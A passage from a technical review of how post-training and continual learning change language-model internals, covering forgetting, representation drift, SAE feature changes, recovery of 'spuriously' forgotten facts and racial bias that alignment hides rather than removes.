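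A model's own correct answers are a training target close to its starting distribution. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives A 75% and B 25%, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. No other distribution without the wrong answer is closer. An SFT dataset containing only B sets a target that is equally correct but has a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that simple policy-gradient training ends at the closest fully correct policy, but the proof relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

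*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT draws its samples from the data and penalizes the model for assigning low probability to any of them, while RL draws samples from the model and penalizes it only for answers it generates.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small image network to name any digit of the right parity, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They then measured how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the starting network, computed on the digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, compared with 71% in language models. SFT forgot even less than RL when its labels were fully correct and as close as possible to the starting network's predictions, so forgetting depended more on what the network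 learned than on the training algorithm.

Activation change was a much worse predictor of forgetting, explaining only 52% to 55% of the variation in the digit network. Models trained with SFT and RL could show equally large activation changes but forget different amounts. This weakens the paper's suggestion that forgetting reflects shifts in representations.

RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to rounding. Their models stored weights in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits, so many small updates were lost. In a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed the same. This weakens the popular explanation that RL disrupts a model less because it changes so few weights.

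The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, and both differ in style from the answers of a 3B Qwen model. The gap in forgetting between SFT and RL would probably shrink if the SFT answers were closer to the Qwen model's own style. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

RL can also move concepts a long way, as in Nabi's GRPO checkpoint, although *Capsule Lens* found that concept axes hardly turned at all under GRPO. The Olmo checkpoints changed most at SFT, but SFT also came first and used millions of examples, so we can't tell from these checkpoints whether the method, its place in the sequence or the amount of data caused the larger change.

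### Six methods on three models

Sinha and colleagues compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, and ORPO adds its preference term to ordinary SFT. KTO learns from a fixed set of single answers, while PPO and GRPO learn from answers the model generates during training.

The table shows how accurately probes told preferred answers from rejected ones at each model's best layer. The scores in brackets are from MT-Bench, a conversation test that another model grades out of 10. "Tied to start" means the objective compares the model with its starting point.

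| Method | Tied to start | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 84.4% (6.33) | 89.0% (7.35) | 76.6% (4.84) |
| KTO | yes | 95.8% (6.31) | 97.0% (7.28) | 92.2% (4.70) |
| GRPO | no | 94.6% (6.36) | 94.8% (7.35) | 81.8% (4.69) |
| PPO | yes | 84.7% (6.23) | 89.0% (7.37) | 76.6% (4.94) |
| SimPO | no | 84.6% (6.62) | 89.1% (7.33) | 76.6% (4.59) |
| DPO | yes | 80.3% (6.45) | 84.7% (7.39) | 76.7% (4.70) |
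| ORPO | no | 78.6% (2.12) | 85.4% (5.41) | 76.9% (4.70) |

KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate, while PPO and SimPO had almost no effect. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. Whether a method ties the model to its starting version doesn't predict the result, since each of these three pairs contains one method that does and one that doesn't. Learning from the model's own answers doesn't predict it either, because PPO and GRPO both work this way and only GRPO made the answers easier to separate.

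The probe results also had little relation to how well the models answered. KTO raised Llama's probe accuracy by 11 points but barely changed its MT-Bench score. DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4 points, but the MT-Bench score rose slightly.

ORPO did the most damage, cutting Llama's MT-Bench score by two-thirds and Qwen's by a quarter. This may be because its learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. In SmolLM, where ORPO did little harm, the probe accuracy didn't fall. The damage could therefore explain ORPO's weaker preference signal, and little can be concluded from these results about ORPO at a lower learning rate.

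KTO's gain may come partly from the probe data. According to the appendix, the team drew each probe's answers from the version of the dataset that matched the training method. KTO's version has single labelled answers instead of pairs, and those answers may have been easier to tell apart. GRPO's gain is harder to explain this way, because PPO used the same version and PPO's accuracy stayed level. Running every probe on one common set of pairs would show whether the probe data contributed to the gains.

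Sinha and colleagues offer explanations that don't fit their experiment. They attribute KTO's gain to a setting that penalises undesirable answers more heavily, but their configuration weights desirable and undesirable answers equally. They attribute the loss of signal under DPO to its use of fixed pairwise comparisons, unlike "PPO-style methods" such as SimPO. But SimPO also learns from fixed pairs, and it left the signal intact.

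The SAE results add little. For each starting model, the team picked the feature with the highest average activation and tracked it in the tuned versions. ORPO weakened this feature in Llama and Qwen, but a feature chosen for its strength may have nothing to do with preferences. The SAEs were also trained on only 200,000 tokens. At the stated batch size, one pass through them takes about 98 steps, which is shorter than the 100-step learning-rate warmup. The descriptions are also somewhat inconsistent, since the dictionary is said to have 4,096 features but the chosen ones have numbers as high as 15,132.

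The appendix also reports that preference training consistently makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct, but in Qwen, every method except KTO had a lower reconstruction error than the starting model. In Llama, the error after KTO was about 15 times the starting model's, but this compares layer 24 with layer 11.

Using crosscoders, Sinha and colleagues found that most features remained shared with the starting model under every method. They report that DPO rotated more of the shared features and ORPO weakened more of them. Besides the problems with cut-offs and dead features described earlier, their comparison has the problem that it examined the methods at different depths. For Llama, the PPO crosscoder covered layers 10 to 12 and the ORPO one covered layers 24 to 26. Later layers often change more under any training, so some of the difference between methods may come from depth.

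All three starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of another round of training on a preference signal that already existed. The team also applied LoRA only to the attention weights, so the feed-forward weights, where Lee and colleagues found the toxic vectors, did not change. The probe results are still useful evidence that similar objectives can have different internal effects, but one set of runs at these settings can't establish a fixed ranking of the six methods.

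### Which features grow with the reward?

Du and colleagues followed one GRPO run through 13 checkpoints over 600 steps, using the frozen SAE described earlier. They measured drift only at the last token of fixed prompts, so changes in the model's answers couldn't affect the measurements. About ten features changed substantially.

To find features that grew with the reward, the team correlated each feature's average activation with the reward over training. The paper lists five with correlations between 0.84 and 0.93, which fire on paragraph breaks, new lines, section markup and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Two more features that grew a lot overall fire on the edges of mathematical formulas and on arithmetic operators. Six of the seven growing features the paper describes concern layout or the division into steps. The features that shrank include one for the things and units in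 a problem and one for connecting phrases. The paper gives no total for the features that rose with the reward, so the share that concerns format is unknown.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because, with only 13 checkpoints, any feature that climbs steadily will correlate strongly with a reward that also climbs steadily. The feature labels are uncertain too, because the team trained the SAE on the last prompt token but interpreted its features using generated text. The last prompt token is also where the model prepares to start its answer, so changes in how it represents the problem itself could occur at earlier tokens, which the drift measure doesn't cover.

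The reward also helps explain the growth in format features. It required the right number inside a particular answer wrapper, which the model used 9% of the time before training and 53% after. With the wrapper ignored, correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, or 4 more out of 120 problems. Learning the format was the easiest way to earn more reward, so training a model that already used the wrapper might strengthen different features.

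Longer training supports this reading, because the model learned the format first and then made a smaller improvement in solving problems. About 86% of the growth in features happened in the first 50 steps. When the team trained the model for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, use of the wrapper reached 98%, and correct answers regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%.

The features that GRPO weakened most overlapped by 61% with those weakened most by REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, while the features they strengthened most overlapped by 28%. In a mathematics base model, the weakened features fired on broken characters, leaked code and endless blank lines, so one effect of RL is to make such failures less likely.

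Du and colleagues conclude that short RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong on its first try and an RL-trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, so those solutions were within its reach. However, the problems that RL fixes are likely to be ones the model could nearly solve before.

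In another test, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on school mathematics from 40% to 75%, close to the RL model's 76%. On harder competition problems, the examples raised it only from 36% to 45%, while the RL model scored 61%. Worked examples could therefore produce most of RL's improvement on the easier problems but not on the harder ones.

According to the paper's abstract, steering with the strengthened features recovers about 80% of RL's gain. In the reported scores, however, it recovers slightly more than the full gain when the answer must be in the wrapper, and most of that gain comes from formatting. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model helped little. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded as the starting model wrote. RL may therefore have changed how long the model keeps using them, which a measurement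 at the last prompt token can't detect.

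## Does drift add up over a series of updates?

Most experiments so far cover a single round of further training, but developers often update a model many times. Whether the changes add up depends on their directions as much as on their size. In a recent series of seven updates to a large language model, drift on general text kept growing under one training method and levelled off under another, but the model forgot earlier tasks about equally badly under both.

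### Straight lines, random walks and plateaus

Let $v_j$ be the change in one input's activation during round $j$. The total change after $T$ rounds is the sum of these steps, and its squared length is

$$\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert^2=\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2+2\sum_{a<b}v_a\cdot v_b$$

The dot products on the right determine how drift accumulates. If every step points the same way, the distance from the start grows in proportion to $T$, so seven steps of 0.1 give 0.7. In a random walk, the steps point in unrelated directions, which are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The dot products are then close to zero, and the distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, reaching about 0.26 after seven steps.

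Drift levels off if later updates undo earlier ones. Suppose each update removes the effect of the last one and adds an unrelated effect of the same size. The activations then keep changing, but their distance from the start stays the same. If neighbouring checkpoints are 0.1 apart, for example, each of them is only about 0.07 from the start.

We can tell these patterns apart by dividing the squared distance from the start by the sum of the squared steps. Over seven updates, the ratio is 7 for equal steps in a straight line, about 1 for a random walk, and 1/13 (about 0.08) for complete overwriting.

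Relative RMS change also has a practical ceiling of about 1.41, the value it reaches when the new activations are unrelated to the old ones but equally long. Further training can't raise it much after that, so a plateau is stronger evidence that drift has levelled off if it is well below 1.41.

### Seven languages, three places to store them

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 48 layers and 125 billion parameters to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Given a word's dictionary form and a list of grammatical features, the model had to produce the correct inflected form. Each language had 5,000 training examples.

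Wu compared three places to store the new knowledge. The first was the model's N-gram memory, a huge table of vectors learned during pretraining. At each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in the table and feeds the result into its second layer. For this option, Wu trained only the rows looked up for the new examples. The second was shared LoRA, which keeps training the same low-rank addition to the weights through all seven languages. The third was merged LoRA, which trains a new addition for each language and folds it into the weights before the next.

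After each language, Wu ran 128 general math problems and 64 coding problems through the model and recorded the activations just before the output layer. The table shows the relative RMS change in these activations after all seven languages. We calculated the "random walk" columns from Wu's step sizes to show what the change would have been if the steps had been at right angles to one another.

| Method | Math, actual | Math, random walk | Code, actual | Code, random walk |
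|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram memory | 26% | 69% | 15% | 35% |
| Merged LoRA | 64% | 101% | 35% | 55% |
| Shared LoRA | 97% | 130% | 39% | 62% |

None of the methods moved the activations in a straight line, or even as far as a random walk would have, but only the memory's drift levelled off. On math, it was 25% after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% after that. Shared LoRA's drift on math rose from 46% to 97%, with a dip in the middle. Merged LoRA's rose from 45% to 76% after five languages and ended at 64%, but its drift on code rose in every round.

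Although the memory plateaued, each round after the first language still moved the math activations by about 26% on average, as much as the first round had. The ratio of squared distance to summed squared steps was 0.15, fairly close to the value for complete overwriting. Much of this movement would not count as drift under the strict definition, which excludes movement that reverses.

An input's representation changes only if the model looks up a row that training has rewritten, which rarely happens for most general text. The representation of the typical math problem moved by 13%, but 5% of the problems moved by more than 58%, so a minority of problems accounts for much of the 26% average.

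Part of the memory's advantage may come from learning less. Right after training on Northern Sami, the model with the memory answered 13 of 64 test questions in that language correctly, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA. In Navajo, it answered 6 correctly, compared with 23. The memory method also trained only about 16 million parameters per language, compared with 2.8 billion for LoRA. A fairer test would compare drift at equal accuracy on the new languages.

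The plateau also comes from one training run with one order of tasks, and all seven tasks were of the same kind. A series that included programming or medicine might rewrite different rows each time. Wu repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B with an added memory table that started empty, which again had by far the least drift on general inputs (5% on math and 7% on code).

More drift didn't always mean worse answers. The original model solved 71 of the 128 math problems. The model solved 94 with merged LoRA, 68 with the memory, and 32 with shared LoRA. Most of these differences coincide with differences in how often Wu's program could find a final answer in the output, so they probably reflect answer format more than mathematical ability.

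### When a small drift matters more than a large one

We can calculate exactly how drift at the last layer affects the choice of a token. The output layer gives token $a$ the score $w_a\cdot h+b_a$, where $h$ is the activation entering the layer, $w_a$ is the token's row of weights and $b_a$ is a constant. The margin of $a$ over another token $b$ is the difference between their scores:

$$m_{ab}=(w_a-w_b)\cdot h+b_a-b_b$$

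None of Wu's three methods changes the output layer, so the weights and constants stay the same. If the activation moves by $\Delta h$, the margin therefore changes by

$$\Delta m_{ab}=(w_a-w_b)\cdot\Delta h$$

When the activation moves, only the component of the movement along $w_a-w_b$ changes the margin between tokens $a$ and $b$. Suppose $h=(10,\,0.5)$, $w_a=(0,\,1)$ and $w_b=(0,\,-1)$, with both constants zero. Token $a$ scores 0.5 and $b$ scores −0.5, so the margin is 1. If training moves the activation by (8, 0), which is 80% of the activation's length, the margin is still 1. If training instead moves it by (0, −0.6), only 6% of its length, the margin falls by 1.2 and the model picks $b$.

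The large movement doesn't change the gap between the scores of $a$ and $b$, so it is harmless when they are the only candidates, but it can make a third token win. For example, a token with weights (0.04, 0) scores 0.4 at first, slightly less than $a$. The large movement raises its score to 0.72, which is then the highest of the three.

Both cases occur in Wu's data. The LoRA methods moved the coding activations by 35% and 39%, but the first token of the reference solution still ranked first in all 60 coding problems where it had originally done so. In math, this token had originally ranked first in only ten problems, and it lost that rank in four of them with the memory, nine with shared LoRA and all ten with merged LoRA. The model with merged LoRA still solved more math problems than before, since a solution can start in more than one way.

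Over a series of updates, the signed changes in the margin add up. If seven rounds each move the activation in the example by (0, −0.08), the margin falls by 1.12 and the answer flips, although the total movement is under 6% of the activation's length. Large movements in other directions could cancel out, so the overall drift might level off while the small movement that lowers the margin keeps growing. If training also changes the output layer, as full fine-tuning often does, the change in $w_a-w_b$ adds another term to the change in the margin.

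### Measuring drift on the right inputs

Wu also compared each language's activations right after its own training with those at the end of the series. A user who cares about Navajo needs this comparison to know how far the activations for Navajo have moved since the model learned it. The averages below leave out Amharic, which the model learned last.

| Method | Drift on earlier languages | Rise in loss on their answers |
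|---|---|---|
| N-gram memory | 39% | 0.31 |
| Shared LoRA | 38% | 0.30 |
| Merged LoRA | 30% | 0.16 |

The memory had the smallest drift on general text but lost as much on earlier languages as shared LoRA did. This is probably because the language tasks look up many of the same rows, including those for the fixed wording of the prompt, and training on each new language rewrites them. By layer 9, the memory's drift was 31% on earlier languages and 4% on math.

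Across the 18 combinations of language and method, drift on a language's own inputs had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss, compared with 0.71 on Llama-3-8B. Within each method, Wu's figures give correlations of 0.83 to 0.89. But there are only six languages, and Navajo had both the most drift and the greatest loss under all three methods. Navajo was also second in the series and one of the hardest languages, so the correlation may partly reflect how long ago a language was trained on or how difficult it is.

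Between learning and the end of the series, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 7 percentage points with the memory, 12 with shared LoRA and 7 with merged LoRA. But the memory had fewer correct answers to lose, because it had learned the hard languages poorly. At the end it got 57% of all the language questions right, compared with 66% for shared LoRA and 69% for merged LoRA. Wu concludes that developers should write new knowledge only into the memory. That makes sense if protecting the original model comes first, but these results don't show that it is the best way to learn the new tasks.

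### Replay and anchoring

Replay, another way to keep old skills, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. If an early layer changes how it represents an old task, replay lets the later layers adjust, so the activations don't have to stay where they were. For this reason, van der Veldt and colleagues argue that strict drift is compatible with replay but not with methods that hold important weights in place.

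Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this in two networks that are not generative models. ResNet-18, an image classifier, learned a series of classification tasks. A small recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries its state forward, learned 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. After each task, Si and Qin reran the same test inputs from an earlier task.

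With replay, the recurrent network scored at least 95% on almost every old task at every checkpoint, but its activity on the same test trials grew steadily less similar to what it had been as it learned more tasks. The correlation had fallen to 0.59 after 17 further tasks. The image classifier showed the same pattern, with more drift in later layers. The relationships among the test pictures, measured by CKA, were much more stable than the activations themselves. This is a clear case of strict drift, since performance stayed high while the changes accumulated.

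Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier tasks. At the penalty strength Si and Qin used, the image classifier's activations barely moved, but the network also learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin didn't adjust the methods to learn or retain equally well, so the comparison can't show whether a weaker penalty would have done better.

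A more direct experiment kept replay and added a penalty for changing the first task's activations. The stronger the penalty, the less the activations drifted. Accuracy on the first task stayed about the same, but accuracy on new tasks fell. This doesn't show that the drift itself helped the network learn, because the penalty may also have blocked other changes that the new tasks needed.

Anchoring looks better in *Geometry of Forgetting* (Kazanskii, 2026), which also studies image classifiers. Kazanskii stored each replay example's activation when the example entered the memory, then penalised later movement away from that stored activation. At the best of four penalty strengths, average forgetting fell from 33% to 24% on handwritten digits and from 57% to 51% on a harder set of pictures. Final average accuracy also improved.

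The two results are compatible. Si and Qin's networks already retained old tasks well with replay alone, so anchoring could prevent little further forgetting and mostly hindered new learning. Kazanskii's networks were forgetting a third to a half of what they had learned, so there was more forgetting to prevent.

### Can movement warn of forgetting?

Kazanskii also asked whether movement gives an early warning. Representation flux is the distance an input's activation $z$ moves between one pass through the training data and the next:

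$$\Phi(x,t)=\lVert z_{t+1}(x)-z_t(x)\rVert$$

Flux measures the length of each step but not whether the steps add up. Wu's memory would have high flux in every round, despite its plateau.

On handwritten digits, flux jumped when training switched to a new task, and the share of examples that went from right to wrong peaked one pass later. On the other datasets the delay was harder to see, partly because Kazanskii measured only once per pass. Flux also separated the examples the network forgot from those it kept, with an AUROC of 0.73 on digits, 0.70 on pictures of clothing and 0.77 on small photographs. On the hardest dataset, Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

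This is fairly weak evidence for an early warning of forgetting. The classifiers behind those scores used the movement during a pass to identify what the network forgot during the same pass, so they detect forgetting as it happens. The one-pass delay gives some advance warning, but flux jumps when the task changes, and anyone running the training already knows when that is. A more useful test would predict which examples a language model will lose several hundred steps later, before it gets any of them wrong.

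### Protecting features instead of weights

For language models, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, limit drift separately for each feature of a frozen SAE. They argue that protecting weights is too blunt because a single weight serves many unrelated concepts. For feature $i$, with value $f_i$ in the current model and $f_i^{\text{ref}}$ in a reference version, they measure the average size of the change:

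$$d_i=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f_i-f_i^{\text{ref}}\big|$$

The absolute value means that growth on some inputs can't cancel shrinkage on others, as it can in Du and colleagues' measure. Training then adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\text{protect: } p_i\,\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2\qquad\qquad \text{guide: } \max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

The score $p_i$ measures how much a feature needs protecting, and $m_i$ measures how much the new task uses it. The protect penalty applies only to changes above the budget $\varepsilon_s$. With a budget of 0.2, a change of 0.15 adds no penalty, and a change of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.09 for a fully protected feature. The guide penalty pushes the features that the new task uses to change by at least a minimum amount, so the model can't avoid forgetting simply by not learning the new task.

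One version stores no old data. It protects the features that the new task doesn't use and measures their drift on the new task's inputs. The other, the replay version, stores the activations of 200 training sequences from each earlier task and uses them to protect every feature.

Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE, a series of eight varied tasks, and MedCL, a series of ten biomedical tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all tasks at the end of each series. SAE-FD is an earlier method that matches SAE features on stored activations. O-LoRA gives each task its own LoRA update, orthogonal to the earlier ones.

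| Method | TRACE, Gemma 2 9B | MedCL, Gemma 2 9B | TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| SAE penalties, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| SAE penalties with replay | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

The replay version did best on MedCL by a wide margin and about as well as SAE-FD elsewhere. Each training step took a third as long as with SAE-FD. Without stored data, the method beat EWC in all three columns, but on TRACE with Gemma the gap of 0.015 is no larger than the variation between training runs. O-LoRA was clearly the best in that column, though it adds new parameters for every task.

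The version without stored data scored lower than the replay version every time, which fits Wu's finding that forgetting follows drift on the old tasks' inputs. That version has no access to those inputs, so it can hold a feature steady on French text, for example, while the same feature changes on the old German examples.

Ning and colleagues wanted a more selective penalty than EWC, under which Gemma either learned new tasks less well or forgot more of the old ones. At a strong EWC setting, Gemma kept 99% of what it had learned on TRACE, but its average score right after training on each task was only 0.41. At a weaker setting, that score rose to 0.58, but Gemma kept only 90%. Adding the guide penalty to the protect penalty seems to ease this trade-off. In a single run, the protect penalty alone scored 0.480, the guide penalty alone 0.385, and both together 0.538.

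The method can only protect what the SAE represents. Public SAEs for the Llama model captured about 57% of the variance in the activations, so the team trained its own, which captured about 90%. The evidence that features separate tasks better than neurons do is also less clear than it looks, because the team picked features by how active they were and neurons by how much the loss depended on them.

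### Lost facts or hidden ones?

A model that stops answering a question correctly may have lost the answer, or it may still store the answer in a form that its later layers no longer use properly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these cases, which accuracy alone cannot do.

Researchers trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as where someone was born. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained each checkpoint on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. If the model had forgotten the facts about the second half,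 retraining on the first half couldn't have restored them. But after retraining, the checkpoint from step 150 scored nearly 100% on the second half, and the one from the end of training scored 96%.

The team calls this spurious forgetting, arguing that the first steps undo how the model had learned to apply its knowledge to the task but leave most of the knowledge in place. Freezing the lowest layers while training on the new people raised final accuracy on the old ones from 11% to 44%. None of the other methods without stored data got above 22%. Zheng and colleagues saw similar recoveries in larger models, including one that had lost its safety training.

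Other studies also point to changes in how models use their knowledge. In work cited by *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Kotha and colleagues found that fine-tuning skewed the model's inference about which task it was meant to do, and Jiang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a loss of instruction-following. Researchers disagree about where these changes occur. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) places them between the activations and the output layer, mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, and suggests retraining only the output layers. Zheng and colleagues' results point to the lowest layers instead.

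Image classifiers show a similar gap between the information a network retains and what it outputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, compared the network's own accuracy on old tasks with that of a refitted linear probe. When the network replayed only a small store of old examples, the probe still did well, but the network's own output layer did not. The gap closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. A few stored images are enough to keep the classes apart in activation space, but many boundaries fit those few images, and the output layer often learns one that misclassifies the rest.

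The probe is a weaker test than Zheng and colleagues' retraining. A good general-purpose network may separate cats from dogs without having trained on them, so high probe accuracy can mean either that the network kept the information or that it would have had it anyway. Zheng and colleagues tested facts about invented people, such as where they were born, which a model can't work out from general ability.

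In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model can lose facts and later recover them. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as hometown, they split the possible answers in half, one half for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never appeared in training again, and then slowly declined.

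The collapse follows from the one-step formula for a linear layer. All the questions about hometowns have the same form, so their activations share a common part. If that part makes up a share α of each activation's squared length, and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient over the new facts, each old activation moves at a rate of roughly

$$\dot h_{\text{old}}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

All the old facts therefore move together, towards the half of the answers that the new people use. The order among group A's own answers hardly changes, but an answer from the other half overtakes them all, like the third token in the earlier example.

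The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each activation to a fixed length. Suppose an activation has a part of length 1 that identifies the person, and training adds a common part of length 3 at right angles to it. After the activation is rescaled to length 1, the part that identifies the person has a length of 0.32. At first this helps the model with the new people, because it hasn't learned their answers yet and its guesses are wrong. Once it has learned the answers, the common part interferes with recalling them, so training shrinks that part again. This also makes the old facts readable again. In a simplified network without normalisation, the old facts never became readable again.

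Other changes are specific to each fact. They start small but keep building up, and they cause the slow decline at the end. One model can therefore have a common shift that grows and then shrinks, while fact-specific drift keeps growing. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change in the output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The team repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using real facts it had already learned. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, the old facts collapsed and recovered as before. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, the old facts never recovered. The team's explanation is that the kind of product partly predicts the kind of maker, so the common shift stays useful and training does not undo it.

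Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought them back, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. The team tested only one pretrained model, in which the edit worked, and the two sets of new facts differed in more than one way, so the explanation for the missing recovery is still tentative.

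## Are earlier biases erased, hidden or strengthened?

Later training rarely erases a bias the model picked up in pretraining. More often, the bias disappears from answers to direct questions but still shows when the wording is indirect. Some biases grow, or first appear, during training meant to make the model helpful. Most of the evidence comes from models' answers, and only a few studies have looked at the activations behind them.

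### Four outcomes and their tests

A bias, in this section, is a tendency to let something irrelevant change an answer, such as a person's race or a user's casual guess. We can write the pull towards the biased answer as

$$s = b\,c - g$$

Here c is how strongly the activation represents the irrelevant concept, b is how strongly later layers turn that concept into the biased answer, and g is any learned correction against that answer. Suppose a base model has c = 2, b = 0.5 and no correction, so s = 1.

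If training brings b or c down to 0, the bias is gone. If b and c stay the same and g rises to 1 in every context, the answers are just as fair, but the bias is still encoded and would return if the correction failed. The correction may also work only in some contexts, for example when a prompt states a race but not when it only implies one. Training can also raise b or c, which strengthens the bias, or create a link that didn't exist before.

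| Outcome | Answers after training | Test inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| No longer encoded | Fair in every wording | Refitted probes fail at every layer, and brief retraining doesn't quickly restore the bias |
| Encoded but not shown | Fair in every wording | A refitted probe succeeds, and steering or a small edit restores the bias |
| Suppressed in some contexts | Fair in some wordings only | The activations differ between the two kinds of wording, and swapping them changes the answer |
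| Strengthened or new | More biased than before | A probe on the earlier checkpoint shows whether the signal already existed |

A probe for race or gender measures only whether the model represents the concept. A model needs to represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", so a successful gender probe doesn't show that the model is biased. To test for bias, researchers have to find out how the model uses the concept. The GPT-2 experiment with DPO did this, and found that the toxic vectors stayed in place but were activated less. This is a clear case of a tendency that is encoded but not shown in the output.

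### When "black" means a colour

One model can show two of these outcomes at once. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B on racial stereotypes, using 9,232 prompts across two kinds of test. In the explicit tests, the model rated how far it agreed with a statement, such as one linking black with a revolver and white with a wallet. In the implicit tests, it paired the words "black" and "white" with other words, some about guilt, weapons or unpleasant things.

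Alignment (all the training between the base and chat versions) cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. A fair model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones. The chat model scored only 38.5% when the implicit prompts replaced the ambiguous words "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake. When the prompts stated that black and white were colours, it scored 93.6%, almost the same as with the ambiguous wording.

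The rise in implicit bias may partly reflect better instruction-following. Random answers would score 50% on the implicit prompts and perhaps about the same on the explicit ones, and the base model scored close to that on both. If it often failed to do the task properly, training it to answer consistently would have made an existing preference more visible. It is also debatable whether linking the colour black with unpleasant words is a racial bias. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial.

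The team switched to the smaller Llama 3 8B to see how the models represented the ambiguous words. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The score is the increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase in the probability of "race", averaged over layers, so a positive score means the model read the activations as a colour.

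| Source of the activations | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", ambiguous | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.038 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |

The chat model clearly treated the ambiguous words as colours. Names still produced a strong racial reading, so it had not lost the concept of race. Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model represented both meanings, but its scores were close to zero even for names and stated colours, so it may have been bad at answering the inserted question. Inserting the base model's activations into the chat model, or training probes on both, would give a fairer comparison.

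In a second test, the models described their own activations in words. The aligned model's descriptions of the implicit prompts mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's. This supports the conclusion, but the result also depends on how well each model can describe its activations.

Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers a learned correction, which the model doesn't apply when it reads "black" as a colour. In the formula above, g would depend on whether the concept of race is active. To test this, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the implicit prompts. In the 8B chat model, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in layers 5 to 14 reduced bias the most, while replacements that began after layer 18 had little effect.

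That is good evidence that early activations for these words affect the pairing, but weaker evidence that race triggers a correction, because disrupting the words in any way could also move the score towards 50%. Injecting activations for the same words from a sentence about paint would be a useful control. The 8B chat model also agreed with 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacked the 70B model's contrast between explicit and implicit bias, and any correction for race it had was weak.

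Fine-tuning worked better than injection. LoRA training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race reduced implicit bias to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the example answers also described unequal treatment of Black and white people, so they taught the model more than what the words meant. In versions trained on all layers or only the late ones, about 17% of the answers on the explicit tests made no clear choice, which can lower a bias score without making the model fairer.

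Both parts of the study compare only endpoints, so they can't show whether SFT or preference training caused the change. They do show that a weaker representation of race can accompany more bias, so a falling probe score for race doesn't always mean that bias has fallen.

### Prejudice against a dialect

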